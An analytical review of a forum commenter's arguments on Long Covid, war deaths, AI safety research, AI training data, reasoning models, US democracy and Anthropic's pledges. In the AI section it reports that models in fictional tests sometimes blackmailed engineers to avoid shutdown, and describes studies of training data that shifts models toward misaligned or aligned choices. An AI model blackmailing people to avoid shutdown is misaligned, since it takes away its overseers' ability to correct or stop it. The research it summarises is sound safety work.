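The longest dispute in the comments was with a critic named John, who thought the studies exaggerated Long Covid because its symptoms are vague and already common. He proposed a check that did not depend on surveys. By Rozendal's figures, about 0.25% of the UK population had severe Long Covid, so there should be about 13 cases among England's roughly 5,000 professional footballers. Those players would have to retire or stop playing, and the press would report it. John had looked for cases and found none, the nearest being a fourth-tier player whose club had released him before he caught COVID.

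Rozendal's first correction raised the expected number to 18 players, or 0.36%, which is a fifth of the roughly 1.8% prevalence among young adults. He then guessed that 30% of the cases would be too recent to have reached the news, and that half of the remaining players would not know the cause or would give another reason for retiring. This left about six, which he thought few enough to miss by chance.

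Seeing no cases is still unlikely if six are expected. If cases are independent and the press reports each one, the probability is e⁻⁶, or about 1 in 400. Even with three expected cases, it is only 5%. Rozendal would have needed to argue that the press missed more than half of the players who knew they had Long Covid and said so.

A better reply would have been that footballers are unusually unlikely to get severe Long Covid. The ONS found it most common among people aged 35 to 69, women, people in deprived areas and people with other disabling conditions. Rozendal ruled out this reply by agreeing with John that athletes were unlikely to have much lower rates. The test is decent evidence that severe Long Covid was rare in fit young men, but much weaker evidence about everyone else.

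Rozendal also offered a list of more than 100 athletes who had collapsed or died. John objected that many were not professionals and that such cases occur every few years anyway. In January 2023 Rozendal downgraded the list to very weak evidence.

Data on footballers' performance are more informative about milder illness, but they conflict. Rozendal cited an article in *The Economist* on footballers after infection, and John dismissed the effect as a statistical artefact because it amounted to about two minutes and three passes a game. *What cannot be cured must be endured* (Fischer, Reade and Schmal, 2022), probably the underlying study, found that output was still 5% lower eight months after infection. *COVID-19 infections and short-run worker performance*, which covers the top five European leagues, found no change in performance per minute when players returned, probably because clubs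 managed their playing time carefully. Neither result shows how many people are too ill to work.

John also cited a study in which people's belief that they had had COVID predicted lasting symptoms better than an antibody test did, which suggested to him that the symptoms had another cause. Rozendal answered that antibody tests miss many infections, and that people with lasting symptoms are more likely to conclude that they were infected. His reply considerably weakens that evidence. The Dutch figures partly support both sides, since symptoms were common without COVID but considerably more common after it.

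### Neglect, treatment and the current figures

Effective altruists usually ask whether a problem is neglected as well as large, since the first money spent on it tends to do the most good. One commenter thought Long Covid was not neglected, because the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had committed over $1 billion, private projects were planned, and drug companies could expect many customers in rich countries. Rozendal replied that NIH was spending the money slowly and often on groups without the right expertise. LCRI, the private venture the commenter had linked to, was still about $80 million short.

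Rozendal's case for more money depended on the theory that the virus often persists in patients' tissue and keeps causing damage. If so, combinations of antiviral drugs might clear it. He cited a study that found the virus's spike protein in the blood of 20 of 31 patients and none of 26 controls. Such findings made the theory worth testing, but the samples were small and, as he acknowledged, autoimmunity or self-sustaining inflammation could also explain the illness. LCRI wanted to fund this research, so his judgement that NIH was neglecting it needed independent support.

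In its 2026 report *Addressing the Costs and Care for Long COVID*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, found that few members had national programmes extending beyond the health sector, and warned that political and financial attention was falling. Rozendal had expected governments to start spending significant amounts within one to three years if cases kept growing. Long Covid now looks more neglected than the commenter supposed, though this does not show that Rozendal's preferred research was the best use of extra money.

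The OECD estimates that 5.3% of people in its member countries, or 75 million, had Long Covid in 2021. Rozendal's figure of 120 million for the whole world outside China therefore seems, if anything, low. But in the OECD's estimates, prevalence falls after 2021, whereas he expected it to keep rising.

| Estimate | Population | Period | Share with Long Covid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey figure used by Rozendal | UK | May 2022 | 2.2% (12 weeks or more) |
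| ONS | UK | March 2023 | 2.9% (over 4 weeks) |
| ONS | England and Scotland | February–March 2024 | 3.3% (over 4 weeks) |
| OECD model | OECD countries | 2021 | 5.3% |
| OECD projection | OECD and EU countries | 2025–2035 | 0.6–1.0% |

The last two rows come from an OECD model, which inferred infections from deaths and assumed that 10% of infections led to Long Covid at first, that fewer did with later variants, and that cases last two years on average. Its projections follow almost directly from such assumptions: if 10% of people catch COVID each year, 5% of them develop Long Covid and it lasts two years, then 1% of the population has it at any time. Surveys have not shown a fall of that size. ONS found 3.3% in early 2024, though it advises against comparing this with its earlier figures. Two US surveys cited by OECD both found 3.4%, in 2022 and 2024. These surveys fit Rozendal's revised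 forecast better than his original one.

He had also tentatively called Long Covid comparable to climate change in scale and social disruption. The OECD puts its economic cost at 0.1–0.2% of GDP a year, similar to that of multiple sclerosis. It adds that this figure probably understates the burden, because infection also raises the risk of heart disease and other conditions, which Rozendal had included in his comparison. Even so, the evidence that Long Covid is a serious chronic disease is much stronger than the evidence that it is a problem on the scale of climate change.

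### Counting deaths in war

Long Covid disables many more people than it kills, so a count of deaths would miss most of the harm. In 2026 Rozendal made a similar argument about war. He objected to a habit among effective altruists of comparing deaths from a systemic problem with deaths in war, often implying that war is not so bad by the numbers. He was responding to a blog post on Nestlé's marketing of baby formula in poor countries. He otherwise liked the post and noted that it did not itself play down war.

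Rozendal argued that counting only war deaths leaves out injury, disability, and the trauma of violence and of fleeing one's home. He gave most weight to economic harm. War destroys infrastructure and drives away investment, and people lose their jobs or leave school. He also suspected that war makes tolerant, democratic institutions less likely to develop. He said all this rested on his personal impression, not on sources.

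Evidence supports part of this. Our World in Data (2026) reports that fighting in Syria has killed more than 400,000 people since 2011, while more than seven million are displaced within the country and almost as many are refugees abroad. That is roughly 35 people displaced for each person killed. By some estimates, annual child deaths also more than doubled, so counting only deaths from fighting understates the death toll.

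Deaths are a reasonable proxy when two problems cause about the same amount of other harm per death. Syria suggests that this amount is large for war, but it may be large for malnutrition in infancy too, and Rozendal conceded that baby formula in poor countries seems to cause a lot of disability. His objection is a good reason to stop ranking such problems by deaths alone. It does not yet show that death counts understate the harm from war in particular, or how the ranking would change, because that would also require figures for the non-fatal harm from infant malnutrition.

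## Comments on AI safety, American democracy and Anthropic's pledged wealth

Rozendal names AI and American democracy as his main worries in his profile, but he has written about them only in short forum comments. Most are from 2025, and those on Anthropic's wealth are from 2026. He introduced one as possibly "a stupid question" and another as a "shallow take". The dates given here for his LessWrong comments are estimates based on their subjects and their order in *All of Siebe's Comments + Replies*, the site's list of them.

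### The quality of AI safety research

In a post on his LessWrong thread *Siebe's Shortform* some time after April 2025, Rozendal gave five reasons to expect much AI safety research to be poor. A lot of science is poor, so poor work is the default. The field is young and has not settled which methods are reliable, so bad work is hard to recognise. Advocates, journalists and policy groups decide which findings get attention, which rewards hype. Many people formed strong opinions before large language models took off, and there is little evidence to correct them. Rozendal also identifies with the researchers and knows some of them, so he expects to be biased.

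That last reason suggests that he would overrate the research, but it is not about the research itself. He thought the field's habit of open criticism helped, but not enough. He also expected less bad work in subfields closer to real-world outcomes, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), but said he did not know the subfields well.

A researcher on LessWrong, leogao, has a similarly low opinion of published work, writing in *leogao's Shortform* that most papers are terrible and don't replicate, and that most techniques look good only against a weak baseline. This supports Rozendal's starting assumption, but doesn't show that safety research is worse than research in neighbouring fields.

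Rozendal also made the more ambitious argument that people who think we are in danger because AI safety is much harder than building capable AI should expect many invalid and unreliable claims about safety. This doesn't follow directly, because some problems, such as factoring a very large number, are hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check.

When a problem is harder, a smaller share of confirmed results may be true, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose half of the ideas researchers try would work, and their tests confirm 80% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones. Then 94% of the confirmed results are true. If the problem is harder and only one idea in ten would work, this falls to 64%. If the tests also confirm 30% of the bad ideas instead of 5%, it falls to 23%. But if the tests never confirm a bad idea, every confirmed result is true, however hard the problem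 is.

So Rozendal's conclusion needs a further premise, that tests of safety are weak. There is good reason to accept this, because people most want to know how a model will behave in situations that nobody can safely stage. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports encouraging results, but calls the evaluations "only proxies for real-world misalignment" (an AI system's failure to act as its developers intend) and notes that nobody tested whether the gains last through extensive further training.

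### Stories about well-behaved superintelligence

In early 2025, Rozendal asked whether anyone had considered flooding the training data of language models with short stories about desirable behaviour by artificial superintelligence, perhaps told in the first person. A language model learns to predict text, including text about AI, and may draw on that text when a prompt describes it as an AI. Rozendal imagined that a model trained on enough good examples would develop a strong intuition that superintelligences behave this way.

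His one doubt was that such a model might misjudge other agents that had not had the same training. He didn't think this was certain to happen, or bad enough to outweigh the benefits. Posting as Siebe, he later added that the ratio of good to bad descriptions would probably matter, and that the ideal might be to add many good ones and filter out the bad.

One reader planned to wait a week for objections and go ahead if none convinced him. Rozendal suggested a research project first, though he thought it would require training a model from scratch. Another reader objected that a superintelligence would learn so much from the world that its early reading would hardly matter.

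The idea was not new. *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise* traces related work to 2023, and its author had proposed "Aligned AI Role-Model Fiction" as training data in January 2024. TurnTrout's post *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) discusses the opposite worry, that writing about dangerous AI could make AI dangerous. There is no sign that Rozendal's comment influenced the later experiments.

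*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reported the closest test. It compared four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens (word fragments). One was trained on ordinary web data, and another on data with most text about AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, including research papers, news articles and science fiction. These documents showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

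They then gave each model 4,174 scenarios, each with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. They had written documents about situations similar to 2,671 of these, and held back the other 1,503 to test whether any effect would carry over. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Training data | Scenarios covered by the documents | Scenarios held back |
|---|---|---|
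| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

These results support Rozendal's main idea, but his proposed combination of filtering the data and adding good examples worked about as well as adding the examples alone. Training from scratch also proved unnecessary, because most of the benefit remained when Tice and colleagues added the documents only in the last tenth of training.

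The effect also persisted after the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained with ordinary data. But the model trained with bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, so the results cannot be fully explained by models copying what they read about AI.

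The test is limited because the models only chose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well during a long task, and because they were far from superintelligent. Average scores on seven general benchmarks fell by at most four percentage points, but this does not resolve Rozendal's doubt about whether the models could still predict the behaviour of untrustworthy agents.

Stories may not be the best format either. In *Special Persona Training*, the experimenters trained a model on half a billion tokens about benevolent angelic beings and then told it that it was one of them. This worked, but tentative evidence suggested that fiction was less effective than dense, repetitive statements about how the beings always behave.

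Anthropic has tried related methods on its own models. In fictional dilemmas, models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, and Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked on this problem in *Teaching Claude Why*. In experiments on older Claude models, they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour on one test of the fictional kind fell to about zero. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

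Adding good examples to training data takes few resources and seems to help, but nobody has shown that it would still help with a system much more capable than its trainers.

### Reasoning models and AI timelines

In 2019, Rozendal and his co-authors were reluctant to act as if advanced AI were close. In late April 2025, he commented on a paper that briefly gave him a new reason to think it was further off. The paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), is about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a method in which a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

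Yue and colleagues asked whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on those it could already solve. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of solving a problem within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt will usually fail on a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If RLVR teaches new skills, the trained model should stay ahead even when both models get many attempts.

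The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind some of the rarest correct answers and found that most were not lucky guesses. Distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger model, did expand the range of problems a model could solve.

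Rozendal thought this mattered for iterated distillation and amplification. In this method, developers first amplify a model, getting better work from it by, for example, giving it more time to think. They then train a new model to produce work of that quality directly, and repeat the process. He reasoned that if RLVR only brings out what a model can already do, it does not really amplify the model, and repeating the process cannot get far. He called this "quite bearish for AI timelines", meaning that advanced AI would take longer.

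He weakened this view in an edit to the same comment. Someone had told him that the test covered only smaller models, while RLVR's most dramatic gains had come in much larger ones, and that some researchers believed the method works well only above a certain size. In a follow-up he added that AGI might come even if reasoning did not improve for a few years, because he saw planning and tool use as the bigger obstacles. But he remained more sceptical that reasoning models could teach themselves to act, since that might need skills missing from their training data.

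His inference also had a gap unrelated to model size. A model can become able to solve new problems just by becoming more reliable. If a task takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it will complete the task about once in 70,000 attempts, so even 256 attempts will almost always fail. If training raises the success rate per step to 98%, the model completes the task in more than a third of attempts, without learning any new kind of step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes essentially this argument and calls the obstacle a "multiplicative barrier".

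Later experiments have partly confirmed the original finding. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points across five models. They attribute this to how a common form of RLVR scores each attempt against the average of its group. If every attempt fails, as is most likely on the hardest problems, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

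Cai and colleagues then gave the models a few of a teacher's worked solutions to problems at the edge of their ability before continuing with RLVR. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the original models. Reinforcement learning can therefore be part of a process that extends what a model can do, but this process is not the self-improvement Rozendal had in mind because it relied on a teacher.

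*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) disputes the original conclusion more directly. During ordinary RLVR, a model became able to solve some problems it had failed 256 times but lost the ability to solve others, so the total it can solve can fall even as it gains new abilities. Some of the apparent gains may be luck, since a model with a 0.1% chance per attempt fails 256 times in a row about 77% of the time and may then succeed in the next batch. But when the experimenters trained only on the hardest group of problems, the total on difficult benchmarks also rose above the original model's, which luck does not easily explain.

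The February 2026 survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* still called the question unresolved. The forecast is easier to judge. Progress has not slowed as Rozendal's first reading implied, and AI now does a growing share of the research at the leading labs, so he was right to weaken his view within the same comment.

In his "shallow take" on the same kind of training, also from after April 2025, he felt "iffy" about negative reinforcement in AI because experts on children and animals had largely moved away from it. He seems to have meant punishment, and someone asked in reply whether AI training contains anything like pain. In RLVR, a failed attempt gets a below-average score, which makes the model less likely to repeat it. That resembles punishment in its effect on behaviour, but the evidence from children and animals may depend on fear or distress, so it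 can't be assumed to apply to AI.

### American democracy

In spring 2025, Rozendal announced a discussion group on democratic backsliding in the United States. He wanted its members to understand the process in detail, and ruled out discussing the latest outrage in the news unless it was relevant to that. His example questions assumed that backsliding was under way. He asked how far the Supreme Court would support overreach by President Trump, what would happen if Trump ordered the military to support electoral fraud, and what an authoritarian successor would look like. He also asked how all this would interact with short AGI timelines, and whether there were any neglected, tractable and important ways to help.

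He gave his own answer to the question about AGI in an EA Forum comment around the same time. He wrote that the administration was attempting an authoritarian takeover, by which he meant a gradual move towards a situation like Hungary's. He argued that people who want to stay in power beyond the next election have a reason to build superintelligence before they have to leave office, since it could give them a decisive advantage over their opponents. In his view, they might cut corners on safety to do so.

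Rozendal noted that this depends on their believing superintelligence could arrive in time. He did not think Trump believed it yet, but thought Vice President Vance might. He therefore warned that persuading the administration that AGI is near, or calling for the government to take over its development, could be very dangerous. The 2019 post contains a similar warning about approaching the wrong policymakers.

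Critics mainly attacked his evidence. Rozendal had cited a question he wrote on Manifold, a prediction market, where traders put a 30% chance on an attempt to seize power after losing a legitimate election. One commenter, formerly Manifold's top-ranked trader, called the claim of a takeover hyperbolic and objected that the question relied on Rozendal's own judgement. Another pointed out that a court ruling like the one that settled the 2000 election would count as such an attempt. Others defended him, citing attacks on the independence of the courts and Trump's talk of a third term.

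Rozendal conceded that the wording made the evidence somewhat less clear and cited other markets. One gave a 25% chance of a failed attempt and another a 15% chance that Trump would remain in office, and he added these to get 40%. But a larger forecast on Metaculus put the chance of Trump keeping power past 2028 at 2%. Replacing the 15% with that figure lowers the total to 27%. The markets he cited were small, with 26 to 44 traders, and he had bet in at least one of them.

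The argument about incentives does not depend on the exact figure, but any government that expects superintelligence soon may have a similar incentive to rush to build it, for example to stay ahead of China. Rozendal adds a domestic deadline, which matters only if leaders both fear losing power and expect the technology before the handover. Ozzie Gooen, who builds Longterm Wiki, had some sympathy with the claim about a takeover but was sceptical of the one about superintelligence.

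### Anthropic's pledges

All seven co-founders of Anthropic have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In early 2026, Rozendal suggested on the EA Forum that it would be worthwhile to ask or pressure them to make these pledges legally binding. In early 2025, posting as Siebe, he had similarly urged Epoch AI, a research organisation that builds tests for AI models, to commit to disclosing its corporate funding, ideally in a legally binding way. He argued that this would make the commitment non-negotiable and Epoch more credible.

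His main evidence was that people often fail to keep such promises. He cited the Giving Pledge, in which very rich people publicly promise to donate at least half of their wealth, and wrote, following Gooen, that only 36% of its deceased original signers had met it. The figure comes from a report by the Institute for Policy Studies, an American think tank, which counted eight of the 22 deceased American signers as having given away at least half. Rozendal's description was slightly wrong, because only 14 of those 22 were among the original signers of 2010.

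Even that may be too low. The report also says that one signer, Chuck Feeney, gave away his whole fortune and that the "remaining 13" gave less than half. The total is 22 only if Feeney is not one of the eight, in which case nine signers, or 41%, kept the pledge. Some estates were also still being settled. On the other hand, Anthropic's founders have promised 80%, which is harder to fulfil than half. The record is a fair reason for concern, but a sample of 22 is too small to predict what the seven founders will do.

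The amount at stake is very large. In spring 2026, Rozendal responded to an estimate that the founders' pledges were worth $37.8 billion, based on Anthropic's $380 billion valuation in February. He noted that a speculative market now valued the company at about $850 billion. If the founders' share of the company stayed the same, the pledges would be worth

37.8 × 850 / 380 ≈ $85 billion.

He acknowledged doubts about that market's price and checked it another way. OpenAI's valuation was about 28 times its annual recurring revenue, and the same multiple of Anthropic's $30 billion gives $840 billion. But this assumes that investors would value the two companies alike, and issuing new shares would reduce the founders' stake. With donations from employees and sympathetic investors, he expected a total of $100–200 billion.

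Gooen replied that many employee donations are legally binding, because Anthropic matched them and employees put a good amount into donor-advised funds. These are accounts at a charity whose donors give up the money permanently but can still recommend where it goes. One Anthropic employee wrote that they had made a binding pledge of half their equity, the most the company would match. Another commenter suggested that people who sign such pledges could at least write them into their wills.

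Rozendal noted that none of the founders' own pledges were legally binding. He also worried that all this money would have a strong pro-Anthropic bias, which binding pledges would not solve. The founders would have to give the amount they promised, but they could still favour charities that are friendly to the company, and charities hoping for grants might hesitate to criticise it. Putting the money under independent control would help more, though the founders might find that harder to accept.

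Rozendal compared this money with the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns 25.8% of OpenAI, a stake he valued at about $220 billion. The foundation had recently hired Jacob Trefethen, formerly of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, to lead its life sciences work. The hire made him hopeful that the foundation would spend at least some of its money well, even if not on AI safety. Because the foundation already owns its shares, there is no pledge to enforce, but its wealth also depends on an AI company's success.
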